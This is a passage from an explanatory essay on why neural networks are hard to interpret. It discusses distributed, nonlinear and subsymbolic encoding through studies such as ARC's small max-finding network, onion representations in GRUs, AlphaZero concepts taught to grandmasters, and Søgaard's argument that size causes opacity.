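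In the 432-parameter network, 16 hidden neurons working for ten steps make 160 on-off switches, which could in principle form 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. Most of these may never occur, but checking regions is still out of the question. ARC looked instead for neurons with a recognisable job, and found a pair, neurons 2 and 4, that hardly depend on any others. Their updates are approximately

n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

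n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

The sum n₂ + n₄ is the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative), and n₄ is the amount by which the newest number raised that sum. If the inputs are 3, 1 and 5, the pair (n₂, n₄) goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2).

Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neurons 1 and 6 take the largest number so far, leaving out one recent number, and subtract the newest number. This helps because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum drops to the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima.

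The analysis stalled on the trained network's other 11 hidden neurons. Most of them have dense connections, so no small group can be studied alone. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those of its hand-built network. It also had no way to handle the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the 95.3% accuracy well, and it would consider even matching the performance of sampling on this network "a major research breakthrough".

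Readers on LessWrong, a forum where the study also appeared, made some progress. One found a formula for the total inputs to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 before the ReLU. It uses only the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest arrived, and it explains 99.2% of the variation. But this reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce that behaviour and had not looked at ten of the other neurons.

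Keane, another reader, found that the network becomes 100% accurate if every number except the largest two is set to zero, and that disabling almost any neuron does serious damage. With only two numbers left, the sequence of active ReLUs is fairly stable, so Keane could multiply the weights of successive steps into one matrix and study it with ordinary linear methods. Each of the 90 combinations of positions for the two numbers needs its own matrix. In the discussion, someone replied, asking for a method that was still missing, a way to deduce from the weights the correlations that Keane had observed by running the network.

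Nobody appears to have published a full explanation since. Later in 2026, a researcher at ARC wrote that the organisation had been trying to identify the structure that training creates, but did not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example. The researcher called continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag".

### ReLUs or dense connections?

It is tempting to blame the ReLUs for this failure, and in one sense they are responsible. Without them the 432-parameter network would collapse into a table of 100 numbers, one for each pairing of an input with an output, however densely its neurons were connected. (It would also be useless, because the second-largest number is not a linear function of the list.)

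But the neurons that ARC explained use the same ReLU as the ones it could not. They differ mainly in how many other neurons influence them. When a neuron depends on one or two others, an identity such as ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b gives its formula a familiar meaning. When it depends on fifteen, whether it is active depends on which of those fifteen are active, and there may be no natural place to start the analysis. Dense connections don't make a linear network hard to understand, and ReLUs are manageable when connections are sparse, so the difficulty seems to come from having both. This is only a comparison of 5 neurons with 11 in a single network, and ARC began with the ones that looked easiest.

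The dense connections may themselves be a symptom of distributedness. If the network's useful variables are spread over many neurons, each neuron has to take input from many others. A change of axes might then reveal a sparser circuit, but because the ReLUs act on the original neurons, simplifying the variables would not be enough to simplify the circuit. ARC's results do not show whether such variables exist.

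Networks with random weights show that dense connections and ReLUs are not always a problem, even together. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studied untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer before it. Each network has 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the network on which ARC failed. The paper estimated the networks' average output without running them. Its best methods beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases reaching the same precision with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

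The method follows the distribution of activations from layer to layer. When a neuron adds up hundreds of unrelated contributions, the distribution of its total is close to a bell curve, so a few summary numbers, with corrections for small departures from the curve, describe it well. In random networks, these numbers are something like the temperature and pressure of a gas. They are not enough for trained networks, because training can make specific, complicated departures important, and ARC does not yet have a method that tracks them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* mentions progress on trained two-layer networks, but the contest that ARC launched to improve its estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes, is about random networks.

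Estimating the average output of a random network is a modest achievement, since the network has learned nothing that needs explaining. But it shows that ReLUs and dense connections are not enough on their own to make a network hard to understand. They become hard to deal with once a network has learned to compute something with them, which can happen even in a very small network, such as the one with 432 parameters.

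### A linear map for each input

One might hope to avoid nonlinearity by explaining a network's outputs one at a time. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed that this is possible for language models in a surprisingly exact way. Many of their nonlinear functions are products of the input with a factor that depends on the input. For example, the activation function Swish is

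Swish(x) = x × sigmoid(x)

where sigmoid(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. At x = 2 the factor is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. If we freeze the factor at 0.88, the function becomes 0.88x, which is linear and gives exactly the same output at x = 2.

Golden froze the corresponding factors throughout a model, including the weights that attention gives to each token and the number by which the model divides a vector to normalise its size. What remains is one matrix for each token in the prompt. Multiplying every token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector:

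y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

The relative error was about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The method worked for six model families, including models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The matrices carry information about the prompt. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that a few directions account for most of what each matrix does. Many of these directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway", "Golden" and "most", which relate to the prompt or could plausibly continue it. When a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" was applied two-thirds of the way through a model completing "Here is a painting of the", the model wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge.

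However, the map is only valid for the input that produced it. With the factor frozen at 0.88, Swish would give −1.76 at x = −2, but the true value is −0.24. A ReLU network keeps the same formula throughout a region. Golden notes that language models are not piecewise linear like this, and that the matrices become "extremely different" a short distance from the original input. Golden plays down the problem because prompts consist of separate tokens, so a model never receives the points in between. But changing even one word of a prompt produces a different input, which needs a new set of matrices.

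An exact linear map at a single point is also unremarkable in itself. For any nonzero input vector x and any output vector y, the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) turns x into y, however the network computed y. Golden's matrices are more meaningful because they consist of the model's own weights and frozen factors. But those factors determine which tokens attention draws on and which neurons are active, which is how one word changes the effect of another, so a general explanation of the model has to account for them. Freezing them, as attribution graphs also do with some of them, explains the model's output given their values but not how the input produced those values.

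### Days on a circle

Nonlinear encoding would be a different sort of obstacle. XOR shows how it differs from nonlinear computation. If a layer's two neurons hold the bits a and b, no weighted sum of them gives XOR(a, b), so that layer encodes XOR nonlinearly. If the next layer's neurons compute ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), the weighted sum ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1) equals XOR(a, b), so that layer encodes XOR linearly even though the computation that produced it was nonlinear.

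Much current research relies on networks storing their variables in the second way. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that recent causal explanations of how language models write poems or answer simple questions are based on linearly represented features. The idea behind this work is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features as directions in activation space. The strong version of the hypothesis applies this to all features, and the weak version to only some.

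A well-known challenge came from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They looked for features that cannot be split into independent one-dimensional parts, or into parts that never occur together. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, and so do the months. If Monday is day 0, day k is roughly at the point

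(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers then replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector.

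Olah soon defended linear representation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), but conceded that earlier writing had confused the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He argued that only the second claim matters much. It requires that a network represents several features together by adding their vectors, and a stronger version of a feature by lengthening its vector. A circle in a plane can meet both conditions. Engels and colleagues agree in the published version of their study that the circles are linear in that they lie in a small linear subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

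The circle is therefore not a nonlinear encoding, since two weighted sums are enough to read the day. Using it for arithmetic is another matter. If the day is at angle α and the number of days to add corresponds to angle β, the horizontal position of the answer is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Each term multiplies a value from the day by a value from the number, so the effect of adding two days depends on the starting day. An expert who can read both inputs with linear maps still has to explain a nonlinear computation.

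It is also unclear whether the points between the days mean anything. Anthropic's note suggests that if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be evidence for a truly continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts with 22 different clock times on each of the seven days, and 99.8% of the variation due to the hour lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

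Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation vector around the circle in equal steps, starting from an early layer, and measured the effect on the output. The output changed little near each day, then rapidly on the way to the next. Moving a day halfway towards its neighbour had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle shifted the prediction by one or two hours. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to form a circle. The later layers do not respond smoothly to a smooth change, though someone who saw only the circle might expect them to.

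### Onions

A clearer case of nonlinear encoding comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 possible symbols, and then repeat them in order. GRUs are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the stored state each new token replaces. By the end of the input, the network has to hold the whole list in a single vector.

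Csordás and colleagues tested whether each position in the list has its own set of directions. They searched for such directions, replaced the values along them with values from another list, and checked whether the network then produced the intended mixture of the two lists. This always worked in the largest networks but never in the smallest, even though the smallest repeated at least 95% of lists perfectly. The hypothesis that the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens also failed for the smallest ones.

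The way the gates closed may explain this. In large networks, different gates shut abruptly at different positions, so each token ended up in its own part of the vector. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, all the gates closed gradually together, so each token was stored at a smaller scale than the last. In that network, a token had the same direction wherever it occurred in the list, and its size encoded its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next.

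Decimal notation works similarly. One number can hold the digits 3, 1 and 4, as in 3 + 0.1 + 0.04 = 3.14. No linear formula recovers the last digit. A formula that gives 4 for 3.14 and 5 for 3.15 has a slope of 100, so it gives 104 for 4.14 instead of 4. To find the last digit, you must first identify and remove the others. The GRU does this by producing the first token, reading it back as input and subtracting it from its state, which leaves the second token as the largest.

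To test this explanation, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. They then tried to replace a token by adding the difference between two symbols' vectors at the right scale. The success rates for all three explanations were:

| Hidden neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
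| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The test in the top row is harder than the others because it replaces about half of the tokens at once, but that cannot explain a success rate of zero. The success of the onion edits in the bottom row is not enough to show that the small networks have onion representations, because onion edits also work on large networks that clearly have linear ones. They probably work there because a set of adjustable scales can imitate gates that shut one after another. The case for onions therefore also depends on the failure of the linear edits.

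This encoding suits small networks because it needs fewer distinguishable directions. Csordás and colleagues count about 300 for a linear code in 64 dimensions, but only 30, used at several scales, for an onion. Defenders of linear representation can reply that the larger GRUs, which had enough room for a linear code, learned one, and that onions suit only tasks where a list is read in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues accept that onions are not a general form of storage and that they have not looked for onions in transformers. But they point out that a language model also has to fit an enormous number of features into a fairly small residual stream, so a similar constraint could apply there.

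Both sides agree that much depends on whether representations are linear. In the note for Anthropic, published shortly before the onion study, Olah wrote that if representations turned out not to be mathematically linear, it would be "back to the drawing board". The onion study refutes the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis for one kind of small network, but not the weak version.

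Nonlinear encoding made the onion networks hard to understand because the usual tools could not find their variables. Linear probes failed on the 64-neuron network, and so did a more flexible probe meant to read the whole list at once. A researcher with only those tools might have concluded that the vector did not contain the list, but once Csordás and colleagues had the right idea, they built a reader that recovered the stored tokens with 98% accuracy. Researchers could make the same mistake with language models, because most methods look for directions and would not find a variable that a model stores in some other form.

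## Subsymbolic encoding

A researcher who has found every variable in a network and can read each one with a linear map may still not recognise any of them. For example, people explain a chess move in terms of king safety or control of the centre, but a chess program may choose the same move by computing with quantities that no player has ever thought about.

### Smolensky's subsymbols

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, called the activities of individual neurons subsymbols. Most models of the human mind at the time were programs that worked with symbols. A symbol stood for something people have a word for, such as a cup, and the program handled it as a whole and could fetch it from memory in a single step. Smolensky made two claims about subsymbols. The semantic claim is that they stand for finer-grained things than the concepts people consciously use for a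 task. The syntactic claim is that they take part in numerical computation instead of symbol manipulation, so a network may need many small numerical steps to do what a symbolic program does in one.

One of his examples was a network that put English verbs into the past tense. People describe this task using words such as "go" and "went", but the network represented "go" as a large pattern over features of its sounds, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

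In another example, based on a suggestion by Zenon Pylyshyn, he subtracts a network's representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee. The feature for an upright container with a handle cancels out. The remaining features include a hot liquid, a burnt smell, a brown liquid with a flat top and a brown liquid touching porcelain. They represent coffee only as it occurs in a cup. Starting with a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, would leave a different set. The network therefore has a family of similar patterns for coffee rather than a single one, and their similarity is why it treats coffee in much the same way wherever it occurs.

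But every feature in this example has a plain English description, and Smolensky admitted that a proper example would use finer features. Someone who found this pattern in a network would need a longer explanation than "coffee", but could understand it.

Only the semantic claim describes a separate barrier to understanding. The house-price network also computes with numbers, and anyone can read it. When numerical computation is hard to follow, that may be because it is nonlinear or large, and both can be true even if every number has a familiar name. Smolensky himself noted that a conventional program can simulate a network by manipulating symbols for its activations and weights. Such a program is symbolic in the syntactic sense, but its symbols still don't stand for anything people have a concept for.

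Smolensky expected such variables because a neuron can only do something simple. A symbolic program gets its power from complex operations on elements with simple meanings, so he argued that a neuron, which can't perform such operations, must have a more complicated meaning. He concluded that a complete, formal and precise description of a network is generally feasible only in terms of subsymbols. A description in ordinary concepts would be incomplete, vague or only approximate, as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

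In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on the article, Stich went further and suggested that mental symbols might not exist. He thought they might be like caloric, a fluid whose flow scientists once used to explain heat. Scientists concluded that caloric did not exist when a better theory had no place for it. If the argument carries over to trained networks, an explanation of a chess program in terms of king safety would refer to nothing real. Stich conceded that a new theory does not always show that the old theory's objects are unreal (Copernicus did not show this of Ptolemy's planets), and called the matter a judgement call.

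His main reason was that networks contain nothing discrete that an outsider could pick out and manipulate as a symbol. Later findings are evidence against this, at least for language models. When Engels and colleagues replaced one day's position on the circle with another's, the model's answer changed to match. A pattern that an experimenter can swap in this way functions partly as a symbol for Monday, even though it is spread over many neurons.

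### Spread over neurons or divided into features

Smolensky's account combines two ideas, that a concept is spread over many neurons and that each neuron has a finer meaning of its own. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished these ideas in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a critique from the same year. Spreading a concept over neurons relates a representation to the hardware that carries it, and the neurons need not stand for anything by themselves. Analyzing a concept into finer meanings, or microfeatures, relates it to other representations, as when "bachelor" is defined as an adult, human, unmarried male. A network could spread a concept over a thousand neurons without dividing it into microfeatures, or divide it into four microfeatures with one neuron each.

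Fodor and Pylyshyn also thought microfeatures were "perfectly ordinary semantic features" of the sort that dictionary-makers use, except that they may be finer than anything a non-specialist needs a word for. If they are right, learning to read a network would be like learning a technical vocabulary, which is tedious but possible. The coffee example fits this description, but the features produced by training might not.

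Fodor and Pylyshyn's main objection was that a set of microfeatures has no sentence-like structure. The microfeature "has a handle" helps define the concept "cup" but is not a part of it, just as the phrase "unmarried man" defines the word "bachelor" but is not a part of it. By contrast, the word "Mary" is literally a part of the sentence "John loves Mary". Without this kind of structure, a network can fail to distinguish different beliefs. Suppose it represents the belief that John loves Mary with features for John as the one who acts, for loving, and for Mary as the one acted upon. To represent the belief that Bill hates Sally as well, it adds three more features. The same six features would also represent the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary.

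This is the binding problem again. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that representing each complete combination with its own feature would require far too many features, but language models avoid this by using binding IDs. So the objection does not rule out microfeatures, but it does mean that someone who could name every microfeature in a network would still have to work out how the network combines them.

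### Hard cases

If spreading and analysis are separate, a single neuron can be subsymbolic. Neuron 6 in ARC's 432-parameter network is an example. It computes a leave-one-out maximum minus the newest number. This quantity has no name, and people do not normally use it to find the second-largest number in a list. But ARC could describe it in a sentence, so the lack of a name did not make it opaque.

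Suppose one neuron in a chess program responds to a feature of positions that no player can describe. Whenever the neuron is active, it adds the same amount to the program's estimate of White's chances. The feature is not in superposition and its effect on the estimate is linear, but an expert still could not say why the program rates those positions higher for White.

This looks like opacity from subsymbolic encoding alone. However, the neuron gets its value from the board, where every piece and square has a name. If a short formula led from the board to the neuron, the formula would define the new concept, as it does for ARC's neuron. The neuron can resist description only if the calculation behind it is long or tangled, in which case nonlinearity or size may share the blame. (The philosopher Anders Søgaard denies that meaningless hidden units are enough to make a network opaque.)

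Some variables nearly match a human concept. In 2017, OpenAI reported a neuron whose activity matched the positive or negative sentiment of a text reasonably well. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suspect that it also differs from the human concept of sentiment in systematic ways, which the label "sentiment neuron" makes easy to overlook. Giving variables familiar names may therefore make a network seem better understood than it is.

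Whether a variable counts as subsymbolic also varies between people and over time. Phoneticians have a concept of roundedness, but most people who form past tenses do not. People coined the word "doomscrolling" only when they needed it. If a variable merely lacks a name, someone can name it. It would be a more serious obstacle if people could not learn the concept at all.

### Unnamed or unlearnable?

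*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's view that a process is essentially opaque to someone at a given time if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. Humphreys applied the idea to neural networks under the name "representational opacity". A network's representations are distributed. They are also implicit, meaning that people have to infer what they refer to, often without knowing how. They may also capture aspects of reality that people are not used to and perhaps cannot interpret. Humphreys and a co-author, Alvarado, asked whether some might be "permanently unknowable".

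Much of this repeats barriers already described, such as distributedness, and an implicit representation may only need a better way to decode it. Humphreys's new point is about aspects of reality for which people have no concept. It matters whether people are unaccustomed to such a concept or incapable of grasping it, because practice can overcome only the first problem.

Another philosopher, Florian Boge, distinguishes opacity about how a network learned from opacity about what it learned. The second comes closer to subsymbolic encoding, but is broader. Ratti, who cites Boge, gives the example of a network that uses non-medical information in medical images to classify them as showing cancer or not. Researchers find such shortcuts hard to anticipate because they often cannot identify what the network uses, or cannot express it in human concepts. These are different problems, since a shortcut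 such as a hospital's label in the corner of the scan could be hard to identify but easy to describe.

Ratti thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic about science. In cancer research, an opaque network does little to explain the mechanism of a disease, but it can still sort tumours into types that scientists can check against clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose the data, the goal and the measure of success. These points are a good answer to the worry that scientists will lose control of their work, but they do not make the network less opaque, because nobody has learned what its variables mean.

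Successfully teaching people a concept would prove that they can learn it. Proving that a concept is unlearnable would be hard, because a failed lesson may only mean that the teaching was bad.

### Lessons for grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to give such a lesson to some of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. To choose a move, it uses a neural network to search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated them:

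v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activation vectors t moves into the better and the worse continuation. The method favours directions in which most entries are zero, to leave out irrelevant information. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Many directions of this kind may represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version about positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested for novelty by comparing how well activations from human games and from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct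 each direction, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved four puzzles for each concept, looked at AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
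|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Four people and about a hundred puzzles make a small sample, and the new puzzles may have been easier. When the student was a network, the researchers also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, and it improved much less. The study had no such control for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues accept that the lesson may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though players at this level already do that routinely.

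One of the puzzles gives some idea of what the grandmasters learned. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, White would have a losing position after the same sacrifice.

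Ordinary chess terms are enough to explain each of these steps. Schut and colleagues found it much harder to say what this position has in common with others that illustrate the same concept. They suggest that AlphaZero differs partly in which positions it applies an idea to, because it lacks human habits. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards. The grandmaster got better at predicting AlphaZero, but this improvement does not provide a short account of the program's reasons, which would make it less opaque.

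The study is nevertheless evidence that people can learn a concept that has no name. It cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues had already selected the ones that another network could learn.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters could learn from examples alone because chess players often train with puzzles. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need new words to learn machine concepts in other subjects. They accept that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept, given enough of them, but this would be like describing a house every time instead of saying "house". A new word makes an explanation shorter, which helps if a person has to hold it in mind, and people can combine the new word with words they already know.

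Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word. In one experiment, they tried to capture what Google's model Gemma treats as a good answer. Gemma answered each instruction several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word to produce answers like the highest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extreme in this quality, Gemma gave one in effusive language, but when they asked for the opposite, it refused. The refusal was informative because Gemma often scored refusals lowest. However, the effect was modest, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

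In the later paper *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words in Gemma for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma what the words meant. On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. To check that Gemma had not just invented plausible descriptions, they put each description into the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but only 32% for a word that made Gemma overuse "like".

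Some of Gemma's synonyms had the intended effect on models but would mislead people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. A person who read "lack" in Gemma's description would know the word but not its effect on the model.

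These experiments show that a word can carry a concept between people and a model, but people had chosen most of the concepts in advance. To name an unknown concept, someone first has to collect examples of it. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. (Natural language autoencoders, which translate activation vectors into ordinary text, try to manage without new words.)

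### Do networks converge on human concepts?

Hewitt and colleagues use the term "automatic convergence" for the view that networks come to use human concepts as they improve. If this view is right, people would have fewer new concepts to learn. Its supporters note that models once barely able to write a coherent paragraph now write poetry and code, and they expect the remaining gap between human and machine concepts to close as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's response drastically. They also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, since people do not yet know how to do what those systems can do. Neither argument is conclusive, because a model can produce more human-like text without using more human-like variables, and Hewitt and colleagues assume from the start that people and machines have different concepts.

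The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a more precise version of the idea. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, it predicts that networks' representations will become more alike as the networks grow, even if some learn from images and others from text, because all converge on one statistical model of reality. Researchers test this by checking whether different networks place the same items close together.

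Two networks could share a variable that no person uses, so similarity between networks does not establish similarity to people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore extends the hypothesis to brains. If brains share the same model of reality, the factors that make networks more alike should also make them more like brains.

Recent tests have weakened the evidence for convergence between networks. Similarity scores can be higher for larger models, or for comparisons that combine many layers, even when the representations are no more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for this by calculating the scores that would arise by chance if the items were shuffled. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removes the rise with scale for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. The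 rise remains for measures based only on which items are nearest to each other, so larger models increasingly place the same items close together, but not at increasingly similar distances.

Two networks can represent the same items as similar while encoding different variables. If one network encoded houses by price and another by floor area, houses with similar representations in one would often have similar representations in the other, since larger houses tend to cost more. But someone who had learned to interpret the first network would mistake floor area for price in the second.

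Chess allows a more direct comparison with people. AlphaZero was trained without any human games, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations. This is good evidence that a network can learn human concepts without imitating people.

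How well a network's representations match human concepts may depend on the layer. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, accuracy fell to 50–65%, which they describe as a drift toward "alien representations".

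The fall shows only that the human concepts became harder to detect. The later layers may have discarded them after using them to choose a move, or stored them in a form that the researchers' methods did not detect. The high scores for AlphaZero cover only concepts that researchers already have and can test for. Schut and colleagues found their unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero as well, so a network can contain many human concepts and still rely on others that people have yet to learn.

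## Whether the three can be separated, and whether size is the real cause

A chess program may use concepts that no human player has, spread each of them over many neurons and combine them nonlinearly. If nobody can explain its moves, the cause could be any one of these properties, all of them together, or the number of concepts. One way to find out is to study systems that have only some of these properties.

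### Eight combinations

Three barriers that can each be present or absent make eight combinations, and every combination exists:

| System | Distributed | Nonlinear | Subsymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| House price as a formula in area and age | No | No | No |
| The same formula computed by two rotated neurons | Yes | No | No |
| Decision tree for coloured shapes | No | Yes | No |
| List of discounts for nameless customer groups | No | No | Yes |
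| NETtalk, as far as its 79 letter-sound correspondences go | Yes | Yes | No |
| The discount list computed by rotated neurons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neuron 6 in ARC's 432-parameter network | No | Yes | Yes |
| A transformer trained on modular addition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The decision tree tests an object's colour and then its shape, and outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. The tree computes XOR again, but anyone can follow it. The discount list comes from an imaginary shop that sorted its customers with a clustering program. Such a program groups similar items whether or not people have a name for the group. Each group of customers has its own on-off variable and its own discount.

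We use "linear" in the strict sense given in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026), where a function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = cf(x) for any constant c. ReLU fails the first condition, because ReLU(−1) + ReLU(1) is 1 but ReLU(−1 + 1) is 0. The discount list is linear only if we take the groups as given, since deciding who belongs to a group is a nonlinear step. This makes it the least convincing row of the table, but a better example is hard to find, because a strange variable usually needs some complicated calculation to produce it.

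The table shows that no barrier implies another, but training may still produce them together. For example, superposition helps a network only if a nonlinear step can filter out the interference it causes.

### Søgaard's argument

None of the first four systems is opaque, so a single barrier is not enough to make a small system hard to understand. The philosopher Anders Søgaard takes this further and argues that size is what makes networks opaque. His argument has five steps:

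1. A property is a source of opacity if adding it to a transparent model makes the model opaque.
2. Adding nonlinearity does not do this.
3. Adding hidden units without a defined meaning does not do it either.
4. Adding a very large number of parameters does.
5. Nobody seems to have found a small model that is opaque.

He conjectures that no small model is opaque, while admitting that he cannot prove it.

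Søgaard adds properties instead of removing them because a model may have several sources of opacity, and removing one would still leave it hard to understand. He starts from small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers. A Naive Bayes classifier might judge whether a product review is positive by giving each word a weight and adding up the weights.

Decision trees are nonlinear, which supports the second step. Søgaard also makes the classifier nonlinear by using it to detect opinionated reviews, those with a very high or very low probability of being positive, and it remains easy to understand. For the third step, he compares hidden units to scientific shorthand such as mass, which is the product of volume and density but is easy to understand as a single variable.

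For the fourth step, he imagines a classifier for film reviews with millions of weights. For a short review, an expert can say that four positive words outweigh two negative ones. As reviews get longer, the list of words that matter becomes too long for anyone to remember. A decision tree with a million nested conditions is no easier to understand.

Søgaard argues that if a long chain of ReLUs is hard to follow, the cause is its length, which is a matter of size, because a single ReLU is easy to follow and so is a chain of two. He says the same about hidden units that combine a great many inputs.

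### Problems with the test

Søgaard's other two candidates are the use of continuous numbers and training in small steps. He does not test distributedness, but the rotated house-price network shows that it would fail his test too.

A more serious problem is that the test adds only one or two nonlinear steps to a model but millions of parameters. If someone added a million nonlinear steps, Søgaard would attribute the resulting opacity to size. Any property added in large amounts would therefore count as size, so the test cannot show that another property is the cause. A fairer test would keep the number of parts the same and change only how they interact.

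The test is also for properties that are sufficient on their own. A property could fail it and still be a cause, just as a spark and petrol vapour can each help cause a fire that neither could start alone. Søgaard considers the objection that his properties might make a model opaque only in combination. He replies that many networks lack at least one of them, and that he knows of no small opaque model, whatever its other properties. But he does not try adding distributedness, nonlinearity and unfamiliar variables to a model all at once. ARC's failure with densely connected ReLU neurons suggests that such combinations matter.

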